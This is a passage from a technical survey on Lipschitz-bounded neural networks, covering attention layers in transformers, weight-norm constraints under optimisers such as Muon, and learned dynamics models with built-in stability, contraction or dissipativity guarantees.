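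These certificates are still conservative, because they assume the attacker can produce any change in the scores that the Lipschitz bound allows. But they take very little computation. Massena and colleagues certify a 1,024 × 1,024 image in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing with comparable certificates. One refined smoothing method for segmentation takes 153,600 noisy samples and about 20 minutes per image, which is too slow for a vehicle that has to react in real time.

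## Norm bounds in transformers

Unlike the layers described so far, the attention layers in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. A transformer represents text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and its attention layers combine information across tokens. For each token i, an attention layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all linear functions of the token's current vector xᵢ. Its output for token i is a weighted average of all the values vⱼ, with weights proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in a query.

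### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product self-attention can be arbitrarily steep. Three scalar tokens, 0, c and −c, show why when each serves as its own query, key and value. The first token gives all three equal weight, so its output is 0. As it moves away from 0, its output initially changes (1 + 2c²)/3 times as fast as the token does, which is 67 times for c = 10 and 6,667 times for c = 100. With c = 10, moving the token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8. When c is larger, a small change in the first token shifts its attention between the other two faster.

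The Lipschitz constant is finite if the inputs stay within a bounded region. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this enough in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible input tokens. Kim and colleagues object that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful, and that the range of a later layer's inputs depends on the parameters of the earlier layers. According to Luo and colleagues, the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

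Layer normalisation, another standard component, keeps the inputs in range but can itself greatly amplify small differences. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so it turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), which amplifies the difference between them a thousandfold. Implementations usually add a small constant such as 10⁻⁵ to the variance, which limits the slope to about 316.

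### Replacing the dot product

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a squared distance, so the weights are proportional to exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d). They also use the same matrix for queries and keys, so each token's query is at distance 0 from its own key, and distant tokens get almost no weight. In the example with 0, c and −c, the slope without the factor √d is at most 1.65 for every c. With separate matrices, a token's query could be far from its own key and equally close to the keys of two tokens that are far apart, and the slope would again be unbounded.

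The Lipschitz constant still grows with the number of tokens N, because many distant tokens can together outweigh a near one. The proved bound grows roughly like log N when inputs are measured by their largest absolute entry, and like √N·log N when they are measured by Euclidean length.

Kim and colleagues compared three versions of attention on predicting the next character of English text, with a fixed learning rate. With eight layers, the test loss was 1.017 for ordinary attention and 1.024 for distance-based attention. Dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound, which makes it a contraction, raised the loss to 1.079. Ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while both alternatives trained stably with 18. At the best depth for each, the loss was 1.017 for ordinary attention, 1.008 for distance-based attention and 1.029 for the contractive version, so extra layers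 made up for most of the increase caused by the division.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, change more of the transformer:

- Attention compares directions instead of using raw dot products. It divides each query, key and value by √(‖·‖² + ε), which makes its length almost 1.
- CenterNorm replaces layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.
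- Skip connections multiply each block's output by a small factor, such as 0.1, before adding it to the block's input. For 24 blocks with constant 1, this lowers the product bound from 2²⁴, about 17 million, to 1.1²⁴, about 10.

The resulting bound is finite but very large, because the division's output changes quickly for inputs near zero. For one attention layer with 128 tokens, weight matrices of norm 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and similarities multiplied by 12, the bound is about 390 million. Qi and colleagues control the weight norms only at the start of training, because their aim is stable training. A small LipsFormer reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet without the usual warm-up, a period of low learning rates at the start of training.

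### Keeping the inputs of attention bounded

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, keep the dot product and bound its inputs throughout training. They measure vectors by their root mean square (RMS), the Euclidean length divided by √d. If queries and keys have RMS at most 1, their dot product is at most d. Dividing it by d instead of √d therefore keeps it between −1 and 1. If the values also have RMS at most 1, attention is 1-Lipschitz in its queries, keys and values together. For larger inputs, its constant is at most

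max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where each norm is the largest RMS of any token.

The model has no layer normalisation. Skip connections take a weighted average, (1 − 1/n)·x + (1/n)·block(x), where n is the number of skip connections. If every block is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole stack. To handle larger weights, the program first calculates how large the activations can become at each layer, then uses these limits to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant. This answers the objection that the range of a layer's inputs depends on earlier parameters, provided training keeps the norms of the weight matrices bounded.

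### Seven rules for controlling weight norms

The standard soft method is weight decay, which multiplies all weights by 1 − λη at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ a coefficient. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm. Newhouse and colleagues compare weight decay with six other rules. The table shows the result of applying each once to a matrix with singular values 1.2, 1.1 and 0.5, when the target norm is 1.

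| Rule | Effect | New singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 10% | Shrinks all singular values | 1.08, 0.99, 0.45 |
| Spectral weight decay of 10% | Shrinks only the largest | 1.08, 1.1, 0.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | Divides the matrix by its norm | 1, 0.917, 0.417 |
| Stiefel projection | Makes the matrix orthogonal | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral hammer | Sets only the largest to 1 | 1, 1.1, 0.5 |
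| Spectral hard cap | Lowers values above 1 to 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral soft cap, α = 0.2 | Approximates the hard cap | 0.979, 0.950, 0.496 |

The soft cap applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to each singular value. It uses only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly.

The optimiser determines whether a rule guarantees its target. AdamW, the usual choice, scales each weight's update separately, so each weight moves by roughly η. If all the changes in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix have the same sign, the update has norm 1,000η. Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces the averaged gradient matrix with the nearest orthogonal one and multiplies it by η, so its update always has norm η, apart from approximation errors.

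Adding a matrix of norm η raises each singular value by at most η. If the cap is 1 and η is 0.1, the soft cap only has to bring 1.1 back to 1, which takes α ≈ 0.159. The program recalculates α as the learning rate falls. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the update lines up exactly with the weights, so the cap can be stronger than necessary and the weights may shrink slightly towards the end of training. The spectral hammer doesn't guarantee that singular values stay within the cap, because a Muon step can raise many of them and the hammer lowers only one.

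### How weight decay becomes a constraint

The same argument works for weight decay. After one Muon step, the norm is at most

(1 − λη)‖W‖ + η,

so a matrix whose norm starts at or below 1/λ can never exceed 1/λ. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that Muon with weight decay in fact solves a constrained problem: minimise the training loss subject to ‖W‖ ≤ 1/λ. If a matrix starts outside the limit, its excess shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − λη per step. For λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, the excess halves within 347 steps. Under assumptions that include a suitably decreasing learning rate, training converges to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, though these need not be the best solutions.

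The earlier single-weight problem shows how Muon with weight decay differs from a penalty. Minimising (w − 3)² with ordinary weight decay at λ = 1 gives w = 2. For a single weight, Muon's update is a step of size η in the direction that lowers the loss, so with λ = 1 the weight rises to exactly 1 and stays there. If the loss is (w − 0.5)² instead, ordinary weight decay pulls the weight down to 1/3, while Muon keeps it close to 0.5 because its decay has no lasting effect when the best weight is within the limit.

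*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) reports that Sfyraki and Wang reached the same conclusion by showing that each step is a weighted average of the current matrix and a matrix of norm 1/λ, so a matrix whose norm is at most 1/λ stays within that limit. Weight decay is therefore a hard constraint with Muon, while in ordinary gradient descent it is a soft penalty. The constraint can still be loose, since the common value λ = 0.1 allows norms up to 10, and the product bound for ten layers with that norm is 10¹⁰.

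### What the enforced bounds cost

Newhouse and colleagues first trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, with 1,610 combinations of optimiser, rule and settings. For both weight decay and spectral normalisation, switching from AdamW to Muon gave equal performance at a lower Lipschitz bound. With Muon, only spectral normalisation and the two caps came within one percentage point of weight decay's accuracy with lower Lipschitz bounds. The spectral hammer did not hold its target.

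In a separate comparison, two networks had the same accuracy of about 45%. The one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,619. The Muon network's accuracy also fell more slowly under adversarial attack.

On Shakespeare's text, a transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted 60% of characters correctly. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline, though that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. With a bound of about 6, the loss fell to 1.20.

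The larger test used a 145-million-parameter model trained on internet text. The baseline was a version of NanoGPT that programmers had tuned to train as fast as possible.

| Model | Largest weight norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT baseline | None | None | 39.4 | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 | 4.130 | 61 |
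| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 5.047 | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 3.567 | 292 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8 | 3.810 | 71 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2 | 3.582 | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 3.280 | 160 |

The last model matched the baseline but needed four times as much training text. The model with a bound of 10 is much weaker, with a perplexity of about 156 compared with 27 for the baseline. Its spectral normalisation used only two power iterations per step, and the actual norms exceeded their targets by about 10%, so a bound calculated from the targets would be slightly too low.

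The LipsFormer figure is uncertain too. Newhouse and colleagues calculated it with N set to 128, the size of an attention head, but in the theorem by Qi and colleagues N is the number of tokens. Sequences longer than 128 tokens would give an even larger bound.

*Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025), a master's thesis submitted to MIT before the paper came out, gives higher bounds for the same three accuracies. The thesis's bounds are 4 for Shakespeare, 600 for the model with 21% accuracy and 10²⁷⁴ for the model that matches the baseline, while the paper's are 2, 10 and 10²⁶⁴. Most likely the bounds were calculated more tightly for the paper, though retraining the models could also explain the difference. The data that Newhouse and colleagues released with the paper match its lower figures.

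### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ means

The bound proves that the model's true Lipschitz constant is at most 10²⁶⁴, but the constant could be far smaller, and matching the baseline may not require a large one. A product of layer bounds can exceed the true constant by many orders of magnitude. The attention bound widens this gap here because it grows with the square of the possible activation size.

In a rough calculation with weight norms of 16, an attention block and the feedforward block after it can together multiply the size of the activations by about 47. After eleven such pairs, the calculation has to allow for activations of about 10¹⁸, and the Lipschitz constant of the next attention block grows with the square of their size. The largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. If activations could never exceed 160, the same formulas would give a bound more than 150 orders of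 magnitude lower but still above 10¹⁰⁰, so limiting activations to realistic sizes would not be enough to make the bound useful.

### Holding weights on a spectral sphere

Muon with weight decay keeps each weight matrix's norm below a limit but lets it vary below that limit. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, fix the norm instead. At every step, their optimiser rescales each hidden weight matrix to a set norm. It then applies the update of a given norm that lowers the loss fastest while keeping the norm of the weights constant to first order. The smaller singular values can still vary, unlike those of an orthogonal matrix.

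With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, Muon reached AdamW's final loss in 12% fewer steps, and the sphere optimiser did so in 19% fewer. But the sphere optimiser's steps take 11% longer than Muon's. Based on the measured step times, Muon would cut AdamW's training time by about 10% and the sphere optimiser would cut it by about 8%. The sphere optimiser also had the lowest loss and the fewest spikes in a 200-layer model. A simpler variant, which rescales the weights but otherwise takes ordinary Muon steps, adds only 1% to Muon's time per step. It averaged 56.2% on eight language benchmarks, compared with 56.4% for the full sphere optimiser and 55.3% for Muon.

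### Stable training and certified robustness

Xie and colleagues keep ordinary dot-product attention and normalisation layers and compute no Lipschitz bound for the whole model. They don't need one, because stable training only requires activations and gradients to stay moderate on the data the model processes. The evidence that weight constraints stabilise training is fairly strong. When Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and other stabilisers from NanoGPT, training diverged without weight constraints but succeeded with them, even when the formal Lipschitz bound was extremely large.

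Certified robustness requires a smaller bound, and even 10 is too large for text. The bound limits the RMS change of about 50,000 token scores, so an RMS change of 1 could move a single score by √50,000 ≈ 224. If the most likely token scores 5 higher than the next, the certified radius is 5/(√2 · 224 · 10) ≈ 0.0016. Replacing a word with an unrelated one typically moves its vector by about 1.4, nearly 900 times the certified radius.

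Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. The gap may be due more to current designs than to a fundamental limit. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds attention and feedforward blocks as small gradient-descent steps, which makes them Lipschitz by construction. It proves that such transformers can approximate any function in a Lipschitz-constrained class. Like the similar theorems for residual networks, this result does not guarantee that training will find a good approximation.

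## Learned dynamics with built-in stability or dissipativity

A learned model of a physical system takes its own prediction as the next input, perhaps thousands of times, so even mild amplification of errors matters. If each step x(t+1) = f(x(t)) can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of 1.1, an error can grow 117-fold in 50 steps. If f has Lipschitz constant 0.9, the same 50 steps shrink every error to at most about 0.5% of its original size, and all trajectories converge to a single equilibrium.

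The norm-bounded layers described earlier can therefore make a learned model stable if the product of their norms stays below 1, but this condition is stricter than stability requires. For example, the matrix [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] has norm 2.12 and more than doubles the length of the vector (0, 1), but repeated multiplication shrinks every vector toward zero. If we count the second coordinate ten times as much as the first when measuring length, the norm of the same matrix is only 0.61. Most of the designs below learn such a measure of length together with the dynamics.

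### Local norms of deep networks

Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2020), in *Dissipative Deep Neural Dynamical Systems*, relate operator norms to dissipativity by writing a deep network's output at each state exactly as

f(x) = A(x)x + b(x).

To get A(x), they replace each activation σ by multiplication with the ratio (σ(z) − σ(0))/z and multiply the resulting matrices. The biases end up in b(x). If the norm of A(x) is below 1, then

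‖x(t+1)‖ ≤ ‖A(x)‖‖x(t)‖ + ‖b(x)‖ ≤ ‖x(t)‖ + ‖b(x)‖.

This is a dissipation inequality with storage ‖x‖ and supply ‖b(x)‖. Unusually, the supply comes from the model's own biases instead of an outside input. The inequality allows ‖x‖ to grow by up to ‖b(x)‖ at every step, so guaranteeing bounded trajectories requires some margin, such as a bound on ‖A(x)‖ below 1. If ‖A(x)‖ is at most 0.9 and ‖b(x)‖ is at most 1, a state of length 20 shrinks to at most 19 in one step, and trajectories keep shrinking until their length is close to 10 or less.

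The condition limits the size of the state but not always the distance between two trajectories. For example, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has slopes up to 1.13, even though GELU(z)/z never exceeds 1. With ReLU, A(x) is the Jacobian, so the model is a contraction if the norm of A(x) stays below a fixed limit less than 1 everywhere.

Drgoňa and colleagues trained models of a chemical reactor and of two connected water tanks, each on 1,000 time steps, with no constraint or penalty. They then plotted the models' local norms. The tank model's norms were below 1 throughout the plot. The reactor model had a region above 1, which fits the real reactor's instability when the reaction releases heat. Such plots are useful for diagnosing a finished model but are not a proof. To get a proof, the researchers suggest limiting the norm of every layer.

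### Projecting onto a Lyapunov condition

Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, guarantee stability without limiting any layer's norm. They train two networks together: one proposes a velocity f̂(x) for each state, and the other computes a Lyapunov function V(x). The model then corrects the proposal so that V falls at a rate of at least αV:

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · ReLU(∇V(x)ᵀf̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

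For example, if V = ‖x‖² and α = 1, then ∇V = (2, 0) at the state x = (1, 0). If the first network outputs the velocity (1, 1), V would grow at rate 2, but the condition requires it to fall at a rate of at least 1. The formula subtracts (1.5, 0), which leaves the sideways component unchanged and gives the velocity (−0.5, 1), under which V falls at exactly rate 1. If the network's velocity already meets the condition, the formula doesn't change it.

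The construction requires a V whose gradient is zero only at the equilibrium, because the formula divides by ‖∇V‖². Manek and Kolter use an input-convex network, whose later layers have only non-negative weights and whose activations are convex and non-decreasing. They shift its output so that V(0) = 0 and add a small multiple of ‖x‖². Every trajectory then satisfies V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−αt), even before training. An optional invertible map in front of the convex network allows V to have non-convex level sets.

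Manek and Kolter tested the method on simulated damped pendulums with several links. With eight links, the errors of their model and of an ordinary network both grew at first. The stable model's error later fell as the pendulum and the model both came to rest, while the ordinary network's error kept growing. They also trained a model to continue short videos by predicting a 320-dimensional code for each frame. The unconstrained version soon diverged and produced a static image, while the stable one produced realistic frames for much longer. The stability guarantee also limits the model, since every trajectory converges to the same equilibrium and the video must eventually settle on a single frame.

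Several extensions keep the projection and change what it guarantees:

- *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020) replaces the single equilibrium with a set, such as a closed orbit.
- *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) works in discrete time and also covers random dynamics. With a convex V, shrinking the predicted next state towards the origin is enough. If V is 1 now and would be 4 at the next state, multiplying that state by 0.9/4 brings V to at most 0.9.
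- *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) learns a controller as well and makes the learned model stable under that controller. The proof covers only the model, so the real system can still be unstable if the model is wrong.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Systems with inputs need a guarantee that holds for any input signal. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, require contraction: two copies of the model that start in different states but receive the same inputs must converge exponentially. Their recurrent equilibrium network (REN) computes

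x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B₁w(t) + B₂u(t) + b₁,
w(t) = σ(D₁₁w(t) + C₁x(t) + D₁₂u(t) + b₂),

and the output is a linear function of x, w and u plus a constant. The neurons' outputs w appear on both sides of the second equation, so the program has to solve for them at each time step. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the program can compute them in order. An ordinary deep network is a special case.

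The proof of contraction uses the storage function V = ΔxᵀPΔx, where Δx is the difference between the two copies' states and P is a trainable matrix. As in LipSDP, each neuron with input v satisfies Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0. If a certain matrix built from P and the weights is positive definite, these inequalities imply that V falls at every step. According to *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021), the same condition ensures that the equation for w has exactly one solution.

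Checking the condition during training would be slow, so Revay and colleagues work backwards. They start with a free matrix X, compute H = XᵀX + εI, which is always positive definite, and read the weights off its blocks. A model with one state variable and no neurons shows how this works. Its update is x(t+1) = (F/E)x(t), and the construction sets

P = H₂₂, F = H₁₂, E = (H₁₁ + H₂₂)/2.

For X = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and negligible ε, H is [[1, 2], [2, 5]], so F = 2, E = 3 and the update multiplies the state by 2/3. No choice of X can give a factor of 1 or more, because H is positive definite. This makes |F| less than √(H₁₁H₂₂), the geometric mean of H₁₁ and H₂₂, which is at most their average, E.

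A similar construction imposes a chosen Lipschitz bound on the map from the whole input signal to the whole output signal, or a form of passivity. Despite these guarantees, recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) include every stable linear system and all earlier families of contracting recurrent networks that Revay and colleagues knew of.

They tested RENs on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet with a shaker mounted on its wing. The models had about 118,000 parameters and predicted three accelerometer signals for shaker amplitudes not used in training. The table shows results for RENs without cycles between neurons. The observed gain is the largest ratio of output change to input change that a gradient search found.

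| Guaranteed Lipschitz bound | Observed gain | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7 |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2 |
| None set (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2 |

At the tightest setting, the true Lipschitz constant was at least 88% of the certified bound, so the certificate is far less conservative than the product bounds of deep classifiers. But this setting nearly doubled the error. With a loose bound, the REN was slightly more accurate than an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) and had about a tenth of the sensitivity of a plain recurrent network. An earlier contracting design had an error of 24%. Allowing cycles between neurons did not help.

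Contraction is also useful for observers, programs that estimate a system's full state from a few measurements. Revay and colleagues simulated a reaction-diffusion equation at 51 points and gave a REN only the value at the middle point and the known boundary value. Two simulations of the equation from different starting states stayed apart, but the REN's estimates soon matched the true state. If an observer reproduces each step of the true system exactly, the true trajectory is also a trajectory of the observer, and contraction makes all the observer's other trajectories converge to it. If the one-step errors are small, the estimate ends up within a distance of the true state proportional to the largest error.

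*State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) reduces the state dimension of a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) while preserving its contraction and robustness guarantees.

### Projecting onto dissipative dynamics

Okamoto and Kojima (2024), in *Learning Deep Dissipative Dynamics*, extend the Lyapunov projection to systems with inputs and outputs. Their model is

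dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, y = h(x),

and the designer chooses a supply rate yᵀQy + 2yᵀSu + uᵀRu. The difficulty is that the dissipation inequality has to hold for every possible input. The nonlinear Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma removes the input from the problem. At each state, the supply rate minus the rate of change of V is a quadratic function of u. It is non-negative for all u exactly when it equals ‖ℓ(x) + W(x)u‖² for some ℓ and W. Comparing terms gives three equations:

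∇Vᵀf = hᵀQh − ‖ℓ‖², ½∇Vᵀg = hᵀS − ℓᵀW, WᵀW = R.

The first two equations determine only the components of f and g along ∇V. The projection replaces these components in the networks' outputs and leaves the rest unchanged. V and ℓ are also trainable networks.

With one state variable there is nothing else to keep, so the result is easy to check. Suppose the gain from u to y must be at most γ, so that the supply rate is γ²u² − y². With y = x, V = x² and ℓ = −x, the formulas give

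dx/dt = −x + γu.

The supply rate minus the rate of change of V is then (γu − x)², which is never negative. A constant input u moves the output to γu, so the gain reaches its limit of γ.

Setting Q, S and R to zero gives Manek and Kolter's projection with α = 0. Okamoto and Kojima apply this version to f and leave g unchanged, so it guarantees stability only when there is no input. They also derive a version in which the energy balance holds exactly. During training, two soft terms keep the projection's corrections small and stop h from collapsing to zero, but the guarantee holds regardless of the values of these terms.

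Okamoto and Kojima first modelled a mass on a spring with a damper. They trained on rectangular inputs and tested on new rectangular inputs and on step inputs. The table gives the average error over five runs.

| Training signals | Test signals | Unconstrained | Stable | Limited gain | Exact energy balance | Dissipative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Rectangles | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.194 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
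| 100 | Steps | 0.205 | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.046 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | Rectangles | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | Steps | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.039 |

With little data, the exact energy balance improves accuracy a great deal, because it supplies correct physics that the network would otherwise have to learn. The weaker constraints have little effect compared with the large variation between runs. With 1,000 signals, no constraint improves accuracy.

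The benefit is clearer on inputs longer than the 100 time steps used in training. On a pendulum with several links, the unconstrained model and the model constrained only to be stable diverged visibly from about step 200, while the gain-limited and dissipative models stayed bounded. For simulated flow around a cylinder, the dissipative and unconstrained models were about equally accurate on familiar inputs. With a different input shape, errors rose after the 8 seconds covered in training, but the dissipative model stayed more accurate. Okamoto and Kojima note as a limitation that the designer has to know a suitable supply rate in advance.

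### A guarantee for discrete steps

Simulating a continuous-time model in discrete steps can break its guarantee. The Euler method, for example, multiplies the velocity by the step size and adds the result to the state. For dx/dt = −x + γu from above, a step size of 1.5 gives the update x ← −0.5x + 1.5γu. An input that alternates between 1 and −1 then produces an output three times as large as the bound γ. With step sizes above 2, the state diverges even without input.

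Luong and Moon (2026), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by proving dissipativity for the discrete update itself. In their model, a multilayer network computes the next state from the current state and input, and the output is linear in both. As in a REN, the proof concerns differences between two trajectories and uses a quadratic storage function ΔxᵀPΔx. The training program builds suitable weights as follows:

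1. It chooses the direct path from input to output so that the part of the condition involving only the input is positive definite.
2. It computes a positive semidefinite matrix from free parameters, sets to zero the blocks that a layered network cannot have, and adds enough to the diagonal to compensate.
3. It reads off P and a scaled version of the first layer's weights.
4. It picks a scale λ large enough to make the whole condition hold and divides the scaled weights by λ.

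The last step always succeeds, but a large λ makes the weights small, which may limit how well the model can fit the data. Luong and Moon improve training by adding an identity connection to each later layer.

They compared the dissipative network with an unconstrained network of the same type on a mass-spring-damper system and two robot arms. Each cell below gives the unconstrained network's error first and the dissipative network's second, in hundredths.

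| Training data | Mass and spring | Two-joint arm | Three-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples, noisy | 38.9 / 14.3 | 32.8 / 15.3 | 20.0 / 6.9 |
| 100 samples, no noise | 11.1 / 8.2 | 23.2 / 14.7 | 10.3 / 5.8 |
| 200 samples, noisy | 5.0 / 4.4 | 10.3 / 11.2 | 5.3 / 6.0 |
| 200 samples, no noise | 2.5 / 3.1 | 7.0 / 11.0 | 2.4 / 5.8 |

The constraint cuts the error by more than half when data are scarce and noisy, but more than doubles it for the three-joint arm with 200 clean samples. This resembles the pattern in Okamoto and Kojima's experiment. Luong and Moon give the arms constant inertia, damping and stiffness matrices, so all three test systems are linear. The results are therefore weak evidence about real arms, whose inertia changes with their position.

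The discrete model also trains much faster. For the mass and spring, training took about 8 minutes, compared with 6.3 hours for Okamoto and Kojima's published code, and the error was lower (0.031 compared with 0.108).

### Training first and repairing the weights afterwards

The designs above enforce their guarantee throughout training, but in *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2023) first train an unconstrained network. They then look for the smallest change to the weights that makes them satisfy a matrix inequality for dissipativity. Finally, they freeze the weights and retrain the biases on new data to recover any lost accuracy. Retraining the biases can't undo the guarantee, because they cancel when we subtract one trajectory from another.

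This method was tested on a Duffing oscillator, a damped mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. A network with 16 hidden neurons followed the true motion closely but failed the test used to certify passivity. The optimiser then moved the 128 weights a Euclidean distance of 1.44. After the biases were trained, the predictions again matched the true motion closely in the published plots.

The published certificate has a serious flaw, however, because the paper defines dissipativity without a storage term. This definition requires the supply rate to be nonnegative for every pair of states and inputs, but with the reported values of Q, S and R, it is about −1 when the outputs differ by 1 and the inputs by −1. The theorem as printed therefore cannot apply to the final network. Repairing weights after training is still a reasonable idea, but it needs a condition that includes stored energy,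 like the one for RENs.

### Penalties at sampled states

The soft alternative penalises violations of a stability condition at sampled states. For the Lyapunov condition, the penalty is the average of

max(0, ∇V(x)ᵀf(x) + αV(x)).

For input-output dissipativity, the penalty is the average of max(0, dV/dt − s(u, y)) over sampled states and inputs. Drgoňa and colleagues propose a similar penalty, max(1, ‖A(x)‖), which has no effect on states where the local norm is below 1. They expect it to allow more expressive models than norm-bounded layers but did not test it.

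Manek and Kolter object that such terms, like penalties on sampled slopes, say little about what happens outside the sample. For example, let V = x² and α = 1, sample the states 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and suppose the network has learned

f(x) = −x + 2·max(0, 1 − |x − 0.55|/0.01).

At every sampled state, f(x) = −x, so the penalty is zero. But the narrow spike in f around 0.55 pushes the state upwards, and any trajectory that starts above the spike gets stuck at about 0.557 instead of reaching 0.

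A verification step can cover the gaps between samples by bounding how fast the tested expression changes. Without the spike, the expression is −x², whose slope has magnitude at most 2 between 0 and 1. Checking it every 0.01 from 0.1 to 1 is enough, because it is at most −0.01 at each sample and every point in between is within 0.005 of a sample, so the expression can rise by at most 0.01. With the spike, the slope exceeds 200, so a valid check needs a much finer grid, which would find the violation. The designer therefore needs a certified Lipschitz bound here too. Close to the equilibrium, the margin vanishes, so the designer needs a separate argument there.

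If the check succeeds, the soft method also has a proof, but only for the region checked. Trajectories are safe if they start inside a level set of V that lies entirely within this region. The 91 grid points in the example would become about 570 billion with six state variables, so grids work only for small systems. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), cited by Okamoto and Kojima, instead use an SMT solver, a program that either proves a logical formula or finds a counterexample.

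A penalty has a clear advantage when the dynamics are known and only the controller is trainable. Manek and Kolter can use projection to force their model to be stable because the whole model is trainable. Known dynamics can't be changed this way, so earlier work used penalties.

We do not know how hard constraints and soft penalties compare in accuracy for learned dynamics. The experiments by Manek and Kolter, Revay and colleagues, Okamoto and Kojima, Luong and Moon, and Xu and Sivaranjani compare a model with a built-in guarantee with an unconstrained model or another guaranteed design, not with a penalised one. The guaranteed models' better behaviour on long or unfamiliar inputs shows that the constraint helps, but a well-chosen penalty might achieve much of the same benefit. When Lai and colleagues compared penalties and constraints on image classifiers, the two performed about equally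 well.

### What contraction rules out

A contracting model cannot have two equilibria for the same input, because trajectories that start at each of them would stay a fixed distance apart. Without a varying input, it cannot keep oscillating, because two points on the same closed orbit never merge. Chaos is impossible because it requires nearby trajectories to separate. These limits apply to RENs and to Luong and Moon's network, whose storage function must also fall whenever two copies of the network receive equal inputs. Manek and Kolter's original model has the same limits because all its trajectories converge to one equilibrium.

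Contracting models cannot reproduce even a simple map such as x ↦ 2 tanh x. This map has stable equilibria at about 1.915 and −1.915, so it works like a switch that stays where it was last set. Its slope at 0 is 2, so nearby states on either side of 0 move apart, which cannot happen in a contracting model. The map is also a counterexample to the conclusion of Drgoňa and colleagues that networks without biases cannot have several stable equilibria. They are right that complex attractors need regions where the local norm exceeds 1, and here that region lies between the two stable equilibria.

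Ordinary input-output dissipativity is less restrictive. Consider a damped mass in a valley with two low points, with position x, velocity v and external force u:

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = x − x³ − v + u.

Its energy is ½v² + ¼(x² − 1)², which changes at the rate uv − v². The system is therefore passive from force to velocity, even though it can come to rest at x = 1 or x = −1. A projection like Okamoto and Kojima's can represent it if V has two minima, but the formula needs care where ∇V is zero. Requiring only an absorbing set is weaker still and allows chaos within a bounded region.

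### Damping and memory in oscillator networks

Gradient descent may be unable to use chaos even when a model class allows it. *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (Munigety, 2026) studied this in a simulated network of 20 masses connected by springs, with trainable masses, stiffnesses and damping. The network's energy changes at a rate equal to the input power minus the power lost to damping, so the network is passive for any amount of damping.

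Munigety first measured the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. It fell steadily from 0.23 at a damping of 0.005 to −0.028 at 0.6, crossing zero at about 0.121. Below that damping, the network is chaotic despite being passive, and gradients explode over long simulations. More damping removes the chaos but also erases information. In a linear approximation, gradients decay as e^(−γt/2), where γ is the damping, so an input's influence drops to 5% after about 6/γ time units.

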